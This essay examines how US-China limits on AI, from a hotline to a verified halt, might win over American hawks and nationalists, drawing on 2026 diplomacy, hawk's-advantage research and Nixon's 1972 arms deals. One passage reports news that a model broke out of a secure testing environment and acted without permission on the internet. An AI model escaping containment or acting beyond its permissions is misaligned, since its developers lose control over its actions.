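# Winning nationalist and hawkish support for international limits on AI

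## What is being asked, and of whom

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements between governments on how they, or the companies they regulate, may build and use AI systems. Few exist so far. People who want them point to dangers that no country can handle alone, such as a system escaping its developers' control, or two armed forces starting to fight by accident because their machines react faster than their officers can think. The United States and China lead in AI and treat each other as rivals, and an agreement that left out either one would do little. In both countries, an agreement needs the consent, or at least the tolerance, of people who distrust the other country and dislike foreign constraints. Most of the research on winning that consent is about Americans.

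### From a hotline to a halt

The term "AI restraint" covers any agreed limit on building or using AI, and the steps under it differ enormously in what a government gives up. From the mildest to the strongest, they run roughly like this:

- An incident channel, or hotline. Each government promises to warn the other when an AI system does something dangerous. Nobody stops building anything.
- Shared testing methods. Officials compare how they check a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. The price is some disclosure.
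- Human control of weapons. Each side promises that a person, not a machine, will take certain military decisions.
- Compulsory checks before release. Each government makes its own companies pass agreed safety tests, which can delay a product or kill it.
- Caps on training. Training is the computing-heavy process by which a model acquires its abilities, and a cap limits how much computing power a developer may spend on it.
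- A verified halt. Developers everywhere stop training more capable systems, and each side can check that the other has stopped.

Political difficulty rises along this range because each step requires governments to give up more and to depend more on the other side's honesty. Verification (each side checking that the other keeps the agreement) therefore becomes essential. The order has exceptions. For example, a promise to keep weapons under human control is close to impossible to verify, yet it is easy to make because few generals want to hand their decisions to software anyway. Just before the leaders of the two countries met in September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

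### Hawks, nationalists and people who are both

Hawks are inclined to meet rivals with military strength, and they fear a rival's gain. When they hear of a cap on AI training, they want to know whether China will cheat and what will happen to the American lead if it does. Nationalists put the nation's standing and independence first. They fear losing that independence, so they want to know which foreigners would enforce the cap inside the United States.

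A proposal can raise one objection without the other. A hotline between Washington and Beijing creates no foreign authority, so most nationalists can accept it, but a hawk may suspect that Beijing will use it to gather information. Many hawks would accept a regulator made up entirely of American allies, but many nationalists would strongly oppose it. Answering one objection can also strengthen the other, which makes an agreement harder to draft. Strict inspections, for example, reassure hawks but put foreign inspectors inside American data centers.

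Members of the current administration have voiced both objections. President Donald Trump made the nationalist one at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, when he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Prescott, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the hawkish one two months later, when he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, belongs to both camps. He has rejected global governance of AI. He also wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios,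 *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

### Who can block what

An American president who wants an agreement faces several sets of hawks and nationalists, and they hold different powers.

Voters have the least direct veto. The United States has no national referendums, so voters cannot strike down an agreement and can only make politicians afraid to sign it. Senators and members of the House can withhold their votes, and how much that matters depends on the agreement's legal form.

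The United States can enter a binding international agreement in three ways. The president can send a treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Both houses of Congress can instead approve the agreement by passing an ordinary law, which requires simple majorities, though the Senate's rules on ending debate usually raise the number there to 60. The president can also act alone, through an executive agreement based on his constitutional powers or on authority Congress has already given him. But arms control legislation dating from 1961 bars the president from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has settled whether a cap on training a commercial model would count as such a limit. Either way, a president who wanted private companies to obey a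 cap would almost certainly need a law.

A political commitment ranks below all of these. It can be a joint statement, a fact sheet or a handshake, and it is not legally binding. A president can make one quickly, and that president or the next can drop it just as quickly. Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and Trump left it in 2018.

Stricter limits are also politically harder to achieve for a reason unrelated to China. Hawkish senators can object to a hotline but don't get to vote on it, while caps on training, or a halt, would probably need their votes.

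Officials have less visible power, since they negotiate the details of agreements, decide how strictly to enforce them, and run other policies that can sour negotiations. Axios reported that around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors made public a case accusing a California mayor of working illegally as an agent of Beijing. These actions don't prove that anyone was trying to spoil the summit, but they show how many offices can affect the atmosphere of a negotiation they take no part in.

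Commentators and think tanks do not vote on deals, but they set the tests by which hawks judge them, and those tests often concern something other than AI. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation, one of the main conservative think tanks in Washington, published *Xi Comes to Washington*, which urged Trump to make clear that arms sales to Taiwan would not serve as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. Readers who share that view could see a harmless AI agreement as a bad one if it came with a softer line on Taiwan.

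### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments had taken one step before Trump returned to office. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months before that, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

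Trump went to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The headline result was the two leaders' agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability," as reported in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to meet again in Washington in the fall. China had promoted the phrase heavily, and Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) interpreted it as a new Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, as much about politics and economics as about weapons. On technology, specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* weighed the uncertain promise of new channels for consultation, which committed the two governments to further talks.

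Reuters reported on July 21 that the American and Chinese governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was asking for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. American hawks worry that an offer to talk will look like weakness, and some Chinese commentators did read this one that way.

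The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it on September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but did not say what the two sides had discussed. Xi was in Washington at the time, on a state visit from September 23 to 25.

The visit produced three sentences on AI, which each government published in its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two texts side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has the same content but calls the technology AI throughout and places the next exchange "in" November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general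 and does not mean machines smarter than people. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text does not support this. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight, after counter-narcotics and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

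These texts commit the two governments to hold a meeting and set up a line of communication. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the line, or what each side would have to tell the other. Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was harsher, citing press reports that the channel might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier phoning each other, and that it lacked both Trump's approval and China's explicit agreement. He also contrasted the summit with that week's news that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of a secure testing environment and acted without permission on the internet. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthrough, but reported analysts' view that the new working groups mattered because they could keep disputes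 from escalating. Both assessments can be right, because a hotline is worth having even though it does not limit AI.

Trump seemed eager to keep it that way. After his meetings with Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Prescott. On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected such calls despite progress at the summit, and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership. Within about ten days, the president had denounced global control of AI at the United Nations, accepted a dialogue and an incident channel with China, and refused to go further. These positions are fairly easy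 to reconcile, since nothing he accepted restricted an American company.

Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, continued to argue for it. In a New York speech on November 10, he argued that the United States and China would keep competing but had to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a small move up the range.

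Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, a tool some hawks want to use to enforce limits on AI. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human control of military AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far beyond, because Bessent described the pledge in two ways in the same interview. In one version "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes; in the other, by AsiaOne's account, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, which the second might not.

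The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention weapons. That omission is weak evidence of disagreement. In May the Chinese statements did not affirm the American claim of a shared position on Iran's nuclear program, yet China's own list of results in September included a version of it. Still, neither government has published a joint text, and more than a week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither had explained how the pledge would work. For now the pledge commits the two presidents only to a principle, and the evidence for it is the word of one American official. Xinhua also quoted Trump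 in Shenzhen as not supporting "Taiwan independence", and hawks dislike seeing an AI agreement alongside such a statement.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again since September. On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still gave the next round as due that month, and no public report of a session is known as of early December. The Chinese side, at least, had an agenda. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed three subjects for November: a shared classification of risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control; rules on which incidents each side must report, how fast, and the consequences of not reporting them; and a place for AI within broader exchanges that include more countries. The reporting rules would oblige both sides to use the September channel. Abiri wants the two governments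 to talk next about what developers must do before they release a system, which is where limits would begin to bind companies.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs high on the agenda. Everything they have agreed on AI so far is fairly mild, and none of it has needed a vote in Congress. Compulsory testing, caps on training or a verified halt would put the matter before the senators, officials and voters most likely to object. Could anyone make such limits acceptable to hawks and nationalists, and if so, how?

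## Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

The usual American example of a hawk who made peace is Richard Nixon. He was known as an anti-communist, and when he went to Communist China in 1972, his popularity at home rose. "Only Nixon could go to China" became a saying. Political scientists use the term "hawk's advantage" for the extra domestic support that a hawkish leader gets for a conciliatory policy, compared with a dove who proposes the same one. They explain it mainly by what voters don't know.

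Few voters can judge an arms treaty, and fewer still could judge a cap on AI training, whose safety would depend on how well inspectors can count chips and on what American spies know about Chinese data centers. A president has specialists and classified reports to help judge such matters, but voters know that presidents also have leanings. When a dove announces a deal with a rival, the deal may be good, or the dove may support it only because he favors deals in general. A hawk dislikes such deals, so his support is stronger evidence that this one is good. Similarly, a mechanic earns money from repairs, so he is easier to believe when he says a car needs none. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025), a review and extension of this research, traces the logic to Randall Calvert's work in the 1980s on why people can learn from biased advisers.

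### A worked example

Suppose voters put the chance that an agreement is safe at 50 percent, and know roughly how presidents behave. A hawk proposes an agreement 80 percent of the time when it is safe and 10 percent of the time when it is not. A dove proposes it 90 percent of the time when it is safe and 60 percent of the time when it is not. The dove may be honest and competent but think a riskier agreement is worth having.

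In a hypothetical 100 occasions, 50 have a safe agreement on offer and 50 have an unsafe one. The hawk proposes 40 of the safe agreements and 5 of the unsafe ones, so 40 of the hawk's 45 proposals are safe, or 89 percent. The dove proposes 45 safe agreements and 30 unsafe ones, so 45 of 75 are safe, or 60 percent. Voters' confidence that the same agreement is safe therefore rises from 50 percent to 89 percent if the hawk proposes it, and to 60 percent if the dove does.

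The ratio between the two rates determines how much a proposal changes voters' minds. The hawk is eight times as likely to propose a safe agreement as an unsafe one, while the dove is only one and a half times as likely. The difference matters most with people who start out suspicious. Voters who put the chance of a safe agreement at 20 percent would raise it to 67 percent after the hawk's proposal, but only to 27 percent after the dove's. The hawk therefore wins over many opponents who would still oppose the dove's agreement. This holds only if the president can tell a safe agreement from an unsafe one, and if voters know whether the president is a hawk or a dove.

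### Where the theorists differ

The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi gave the idea its best-known mathematical form in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). In their model, politicians in office know more than voters about the state of the world but cannot fully pass it on, because voters are also unsure of the politicians' ideology. The paper's 1995 draft places every policy on a line from dovish to hawkish. Each voter's favorite point on the line depends on personal taste and on outside circumstances, such as how likely the enemy is to keep the peace. Good news about the enemy moves everyone's favorite point toward the dovish end. The governing party's favorite point depends on the same circumstances, its own taste, and a shift caused by its internal politics that only the party knows about. The party sees the circumstances, commits to a policy and then faces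 an election. Voters see only the policy and must guess how much of it reflects the outside world and how much reflects the party.

A simplified version of the model leaves out the party's wish to win the election. The typical dove is at −2, the typical hawk at +2 and the median voter (the one in the middle, whose vote decides a two-party election) at 0. Suppose each leader proposes a very conciliatory policy at −3. The dove has moved one step from the usual position and the hawk five. If circumstances and internal politics vary equally, voters should attribute half of any move to circumstances. They therefore infer that circumstances favor conciliation by half a step if the dove makes the proposal and by two and a half steps if the hawk does. The median voter's preferred policy moves to −0.5 after the dove's proposal and to −2.5 after the hawk's. The same proposal is then 2.5 steps from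 what that voter wants if it comes from the dove, but only half a step away if it comes from the hawk.

In the full model, moderate steps are still more likely to come from the party that has always favored them, and only drastic steps become more likely from the other side. The 1995 draft says this reversal requires that the change be large and rare, that the leader need majority support, and that voters decide before they can see the results. The proposal must also bind the leader to some degree, as a bill sent to Congress does. By that reasoning, whether a president is a hawk or a dove should matter little for a hotline between Washington and Beijing and a good deal for caps on AI training. Voters should also learn little from a non-binding statement, whoever signs it.

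Two other economists, Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter, published a rival account, *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, in the same year (1998). It separates issues of information, on which everyone could agree if they knew the facts, from issues of values, on which agreement is impossible. Politicians know which kind of issue they face, and voters do not. Voters in this account are therefore unsure whether facts could settle the quarrel with the enemy at all, whereas Cukierman and Tommasi's voters are unsure how things stand with the enemy. A right-wing president who adopts a left-wing policy gives voters reason to think that facts could settle the quarrel. In a later post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Candidate selection in an "only Nixon can go to China" world* (2013), Cowen gave the example of Gerhard Schröder, the center-left German chancellor who reformed the labor market. He also conceded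 that the effect does not always operate, since it was not Mao who deregulated China's economy.

A trusted hawk could change minds about whether China could secretly break a cap on AI training, because that is largely a question of fact. A hawk's word should count for much less on whether to give foreign officials any say over American companies, which is mostly a question of values. A hawkish president might therefore satisfy hawks without persuading nationalists.

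Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, added an electoral motive in 2005. In Goldfien's summary, the leader of a hawkish party who pursues diplomacy moves toward the median voter. Dovish leaders have the opposite incentive and may take hawkish positions to avoid looking soft. In this account, voters learn that the leader is more moderate than they feared, while in the other two they learn something about the policy. Both can happen at once. If voters come to believe that the deal is safe, their support for it may last after the president who signed it leaves office. If they only conclude that the president is reasonable, he gains support but the deal may not.

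### What the experiments found

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) called the earlier evidence for the hawk's advantage "mixed" and tested whether the advantage exists with survey experiments. These are polls in which people are randomly assigned to groups that read different texts, so that differences in the groups' answers come from the texts.

In April and May 2017, the polling firm YouGov presented 1,200 American adults with a scenario that Mattes and Weeks (2018) described in an article for general readers. It was set in 2027, when relations between the United States and China were very tense and the Arctic was a flash point. Each respondent read about a fictional President Richards, who was randomly a hawk or a dove and, independently, a Republican or a Democrat. Half of the respondents then read that Richards had withdrawn American troops from the Arctic and canceled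 military exercises there, and half that he had kept to existing policy. They said whether they approved of how he was doing his job and answered questions about their reasons. Finally, they learned how China had reacted and rated him again.

Conciliation was unpopular whoever tried it. *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), a Good Authority article by the same two researchers, reports that it raised disapproval of a dovish Richards by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. The hawk's advantage of about 23 points is large for an experiment of this kind, but disapproval of the hawk still rose, so the result does not suggest that a hawk would gain approval by making peace with China.

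Even when China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished the hawkish version of Richards much less than the dovish one. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, the only gain for either version in the experiment, while the dove still lost approval. That last finding is hard to explain with a theory based purely on information. Once China has cooperated, voters have less need of the president's word that the gesture was wise, so the label ought to matter less. The finding fits Schultz's account better, because a successful gesture still makes the hawk look moderate and the dove look like a dove. Mattes and Weeks asked about both mechanisms and found support for both. When a hawk tried conciliation, respondents were more confident that it served the national interest and more likely to see the president as a moderate.

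In the scenario, Richards withdrew troops and got no promise in return. A verifiable AI cap that bound China equally would require less trust, so both the penalty and the hawk's advantage might be smaller. The Chinese leader's reputation would matter too, since Americans in a later survey were warier of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk.

An earlier and larger pair of experiments examined the role of party. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) starts from the observation that voters know little about foreign policy and fill the gaps with party reputations, which make Democrats seem more dovish than Republicans. In the first experiment, in 2006, about 10,400 people read about a foreign government massing troops on a smaller neighbor's border. The researchers randomly varied the American president's party, what he said, whether the opposition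 in Congress backed him, and whether he stayed out or threatened force and then backed down. The second experiment, run during the 2008 election campaign, added a foreign concession, a successful war and an unsuccessful war. Both wars lasted 12 months and killed more than 4,000 Americans.

Among independents, Republican presidents had higher approval than Democrats after peaceful outcomes. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republicans after losing a war. When the opposition criticized the president, a Democrat could get higher approval by fighting a war that achieved nothing than by staying out. These results fit the theory that voters give more credit to a Republican who keeps the peace and are more willing to believe a Democrat who says a war was necessary. However, peace in these scenarios meant declining to defend a third country, not signing an agreement with a rival.

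Trager and Vavreck also found that voters apply the same reasoning to Congress. Support from Republican legislators raised the approval of Democratic presidents who chose peace, while support from Democratic legislators helped Republican presidents only when they went to war. A dove can apparently gain some credibility from a hawk's support. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz apply this idea to Senate votes on arms treaties.

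Participants in these experiments read what kind of president they were dealing with, but outside the experiments the labels are less clear. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were hawks or doves, without defining the words, 20 percent said hawk, 31 percent said dove and about half were unsure. In a separate YouGov test in 2026, 14 percent described themselves as people who think the United States should use military force frequently, but 20 percent did so when the question attached the word "hawk" to that position. The label evidently attracted some people who would not otherwise have chosen the position. Voters this unclear about their own type may be just as unclear about a president's, and would then have to judge by party or general demeanor.

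### How far the theory holds outside the laboratory

Goldfien cites several statistical and historical studies that find cooperation wins more domestic support when hawks carry it out. Other research he reviews shows that leaders suffer politically at home for cooperating too much with rivals, and that dovish leaders tend to open talks when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. That timing suggests that doves themselves believe hawks have an advantage.

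Israelis' response to Menachem Begin's peace with Egypt illustrates the reasoning in the worked example. Begin, a hardliner, became prime minister in 1977 and soon agreed to return the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in exchange for peace. The Israeli scholar Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, whom Goldfien quotes, wrote that the public saw the concessions as reasonable, on the logic that if Begin had accepted them despite his beliefs, "then indeed there must be no other choice". Just before parliament voted, 75 percent of Israelis supported the deal. Nobody can know how they would have received the same terms from a dove, and they had also warmed to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, who had flown to Jerusalem to make his offer in person.

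Scholars disagree about whether Sadat was a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi list him among the hawks who made peace, noting that he had mounted a relatively effective war against Israel. Goldfien classifies him as a dove because he was already seeking a settlement when he came to power in 1970. A theory about hawks is hard to test if scholars can label leaders after they know the outcome. Goldfien guards against this by judging leaders only on what they believed before the peace process began.

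Goldfien also argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An elected leader has to persuade a public that knows less than he does. An unelected leader answers at most to senior officials, who are already well informed and don't need to rely on his reputation. Goldfien therefore expects doves to be the better peacemakers in autocracies, because they want agreement and have less opposition to fear. Senators who receive classified briefings are in some ways closer to those officials than to voters, so a president's hawkish record should impress them less than it impresses the public, though Goldfien does not draw this implication himself.

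The theory's biggest practical weakness is that hawks have to want an agreement before they can sell one. Goldfien describes a trade-off in which voters are more likely to believe hawks who seek peace, but hawks are less willing than doves to seek it. Joe Clare, whose research he cites, found that doves' sincerity can make them attractive partners to foreign governments. The famous cases hide this problem because they include only hawks who acted, not those who passed up a safe agreement. Goldfien's own two cases, Begin with Sadat and Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, both ended in success, and he leaves it to later researchers to count how often hawks and doves try and succeed across all rivalries.

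Varying the worked example shows what this does to the hawk's advantage. All the figures are invented, and voters again begin at 50 percent.

| Leader | Proposes if safe | Proposes if unsafe | Voters' belief after a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Dove | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Extreme hawk | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| Hawk who has come to enjoy signing deals | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Leader who is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove | 85% | 35% | 71% |
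| Leader whose proposals have nothing to do with safety | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voters would trust the extreme hawk more than anyone else in the table, but that president would pass up four out of five safe agreements. The deal-loving hawk has the opposite problem. If hawks make peace often, and not only when it is safe, voters should eventually notice and learn little more from the label "hawk" than from "dove." Cukierman and Tommasi's model avoids this because such reversals are rare in it. Their 1997 draft shows that the reversals tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances. The theory's conditions don't cover a hawk who makes peace repeatedly in ordinary times.

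The experiments cannot show how quickly a reputation fades, because President Richards had no history beyond a few lines of text. He also had no opponents on television, and Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that their scenarios lack a real political context and that the way news reaches people could change how they judge it. *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) adds that many voters now disapprove of almost anything a president from the other party does, so a Republican who makes peace may get little credit from Democrats who like peace. It also points out that voters forget, and that Barack Obama's gain in approval after American forces killed Osama bin Laden lasted only a few weeks.

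### A leader who swings both ways

In May 2018, Donald Trump, who had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" the year before, was preparing to meet its leader. Two groups of scholars applied the theory to him, both assuming that he was a hawk. Mattes and Weeks thought his record would probably limit the political damage of the meeting at home. Kreps and colleagues doubted it, partly because a hawk must be moderate enough to make concessions, as Nixon was over Taiwan, and they were not sure that Trump was.

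If voters think the president is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove, the table's fifth row applies. His proposal raises their confidence to 71 percent, less than a known hawk's would and more than a known dove's. Doves make more proposals than hawks, so once he has made one, the chance that he is a hawk falls from 50 percent to about 38, which weakens the hawkish reputation he was relying on.

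The case in the sixth row is worse for him. Voters may conclude that a president's threats and friendly gestures depend on his mood or the news and reveal nothing about the rival. They then learn nothing from his offer and keep their earlier view, which for hawks and nationalists is usually distrust. His earlier threats may also count against him. Trager and Vavreck found that Americans dislike it when a president of either party threatens force and then backs down, especially when the threat was specific. A leader who alternates between precise threats and warm summits could therefore lose support for backing down without gaining any for making peace.

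Trump's statements on AI are more consistent than his statements on China. If he proposed a binding limit, people who share his dislike of global control and new guardrails would have reason to listen, because they would not expect him to propose one. But his reputation for disliking regulation may not reassure someone who worries that China will cheat. His record on China is mixed, with tighter chip controls but also his reported remarks on Taiwan. A senator who worries more about China than about regulation could reasonably want the endorsement of a more consistent hawk.

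## How Nixon won support for the 1972 agreements with Moscow

Richard Nixon had been known as an anti-communist since the 1940s, and American planes were bombing North Vietnam when he flew to Moscow in May 1972 to sign two nuclear agreements with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. An interim agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Senate approved each by 88 votes to 2. The archives show that winning this support took three years of bargaining and that Nixon doubted his reputation would be enough.

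### A missile defense that nearly lost

Anti-ballistic missiles intercept and destroy incoming warheads. The Soviet Union had some around Moscow, and in March 1969 Nixon proposed an American system, Safeguard, with twelve planned sites. The first two would protect Minuteman missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. During the fight over Safeguard, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, could destroy the Minuteman force in a first strike. Senator J. William Fulbright accused the administration of using scare tactics to sell an unpopular weapon (Hunt 2015, *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973*, an official Pentagon history).

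The Senate voted on Safeguard on August 6, 1969. Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, wanted to end research on it as well as deployment. The other opponents would have allowed research, but they rewrote their amendment to suit her. The vote tied 50–50, which under Senate rules defeated the amendment. Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, though his vote was unnecessary, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* noted. The opponents then proposed their original version, which lost 51 to 49, with Smith voting no.

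Laird had met privately with Smith beforehand and told her that without Safeguard the Soviets would have no reason to sign the arms agreement she wanted. She told him that William Lewis, her assistant and close companion, had not received enough credit for his service as an Air Force reserve general. Laird promised to arrange some recognition and to keep Lewis in his reserve post at the Pentagon. Hunt thinks lobbying probably helped save the program. Nixon took credit for the victory, though Laird thought he was a poor lobbyist who never asked a senator for a commitment.

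Safeguard also gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Laird said after leaving office that if he had lost the Senate vote, "we never would have had the [SALT] treaty." The timing partly supports him, since the Soviets agreed to a date for talks only after the vote, though they were also waiting for border clashes with China to die down. By the end of 1969 Nixon wanted to start building more sites "if only for bargaining effect."

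But Congress had to fund this bargaining chip. In the summer of 1970 the administration asked senators for money to defend missile silos while its negotiators offered to ban missile defenses or confine them to the two capitals. "We are in a terrible trap," said John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. That August the Senate voted 52 to 47 to keep the money for additional sites, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*. The following April the White House counted 51 senators ready to vote against the next year's program.

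Nixon therefore had good reason to trade Safeguard while he still had it. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, opposition to the Vietnam War and weak support in Congress for missile defense and military spending put the White House under pressure to reach some settlement. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, negotiated in secret with the Soviet ambassador, without telling most senior officials. On May 20, 1971, the two governments announced the outline of a deal that would limit missile defenses and some offensive weapons together.

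### The terms

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. Each side would check the other's compliance by its own means, mainly satellites, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors.

The interim agreement left the Soviet Union ahead in launchers. Poole (2013), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*, gives the figures:

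| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before older ones had to go | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each submarine launcher above the lower figure had to replace an older launcher, so the totals came to 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 38 percent. Critics could easily quote that number, while the administration's answer took longer to explain. The agreement did not count bombers, of which the United States had more, or limit MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that each fly to a separate target. The United States led in that technology and so had more warheads.

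### What the military asked for

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disliked these numbers. In November 1971 they had asked for equal totals of 2,375 strategic weapons on each side and for three American missile-defense sites, and they got neither. Nixon still needed their approval, because hawkish senators would want to know what the generals and admirals thought. Admiral Thomas Moorer was their chairman, and in March Kissinger told Laird that "if Moorer can't line up the Chiefs, then maybe we shouldn't reappoint him."

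On May 1 Moorer told Nixon that the Chiefs would support the deal only if the government immediately accelerated Trident, a new missile submarine. They expected the Soviets to add many weapons over the next five years while the United States added no new systems. At the summit the Soviets tried to keep some older submarines out of the count, and on the evening of May 25 the Chiefs had to decide within hours whether they could accept a compromise. Moorer offered a statement that they would "acquiesce" if the government sped up its weapons programs. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, asked for more supportive wording. The Chiefs considered "concur," "endorse," "consent" and "accept" before Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, suggested "in accord." The statement kept the condition about weapons programs.

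A week after the signing, they put their demands in writing. They wanted three "assurances": intelligence good enough to catch Soviet cheating, aggressive modernization of American weapons, and vigorous research. They also urged the government to keep up the pace on Trident and the B-1 bomber. Laird made his own support largely conditional on Congress funding such improvements, according to the OSD Historical Office.

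Nixon gave up little by agreeing to the new weapons. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz point out in *The Ratification Premium* that he had asked for Trident money before the summit, and that Kissinger later described the concessions as steps the administration was "determined to do anyway." The weapons also came slowly, with the first Trident submarine entering service in 1981 and the first B-1 in 1986.

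The conditions gave critics an argument too. In a critique republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), William Van Cleave, a former adviser on the talks, observed that the negotiators, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs had all acknowledged that the agreements were unsatisfactory unless the government later met certain conditions.

### Winning over the hawks one by one

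Kissinger briefed hawkish members of Congress on May 19, the day before Nixon left for Moscow, and reported to the president that afternoon. The White House taping system recorded their discussion, which the Office of the Historian published as *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Kissinger said that Henry "Scoop" Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who had fought hard for Safeguard, "went through the roof" over the limits on missile defense. After Kissinger showed him the military's recommendations, Jackson said he would not oppose the president. John Stennis and John Tower, two other influential hawks, had also been won over.

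At the briefing, Kissinger told the group that the Joint Chiefs had insisted on a site to defend Washington. Moorer, who was there, recorded afterward that Kissinger had not mentioned that the Chiefs were choosing between only two options and had actually wanted three sites.

Two other senators, Peter Dominick and James Buckley, objected that any agreement, even one on better terms, would make Congress less willing to pay for new weapons. Nixon told Kissinger that they would insist on the new submarine.

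The next day Nixon dictated his orders to Haig. The White House's *Memorandum for Al Haig* (1972) shows that he feared a "massive right-wing revolt" and wanted a small team to "pick off" conservative senators and opinion makers before they heard the news from Moscow and committed themselves against it. The senators he named included Barry Goldwater, Tower, Dominick and Jackson, and he wanted the physicist Edward Teller to lobby for the deal. The team was to say that the Soviets had not fooled the president, that the military supported him, and that he would push ahead as fast as possible with every weapon the agreement left out. Nixon gave Haig a different reason for the deal, which was that Congress would not pay to continue the arms race, and said the right would never understand this. He also ordered at least 1,200 air sorties a day in Vietnam while he was away, so nobody could suggest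 he had eased off the war to get a treaty.

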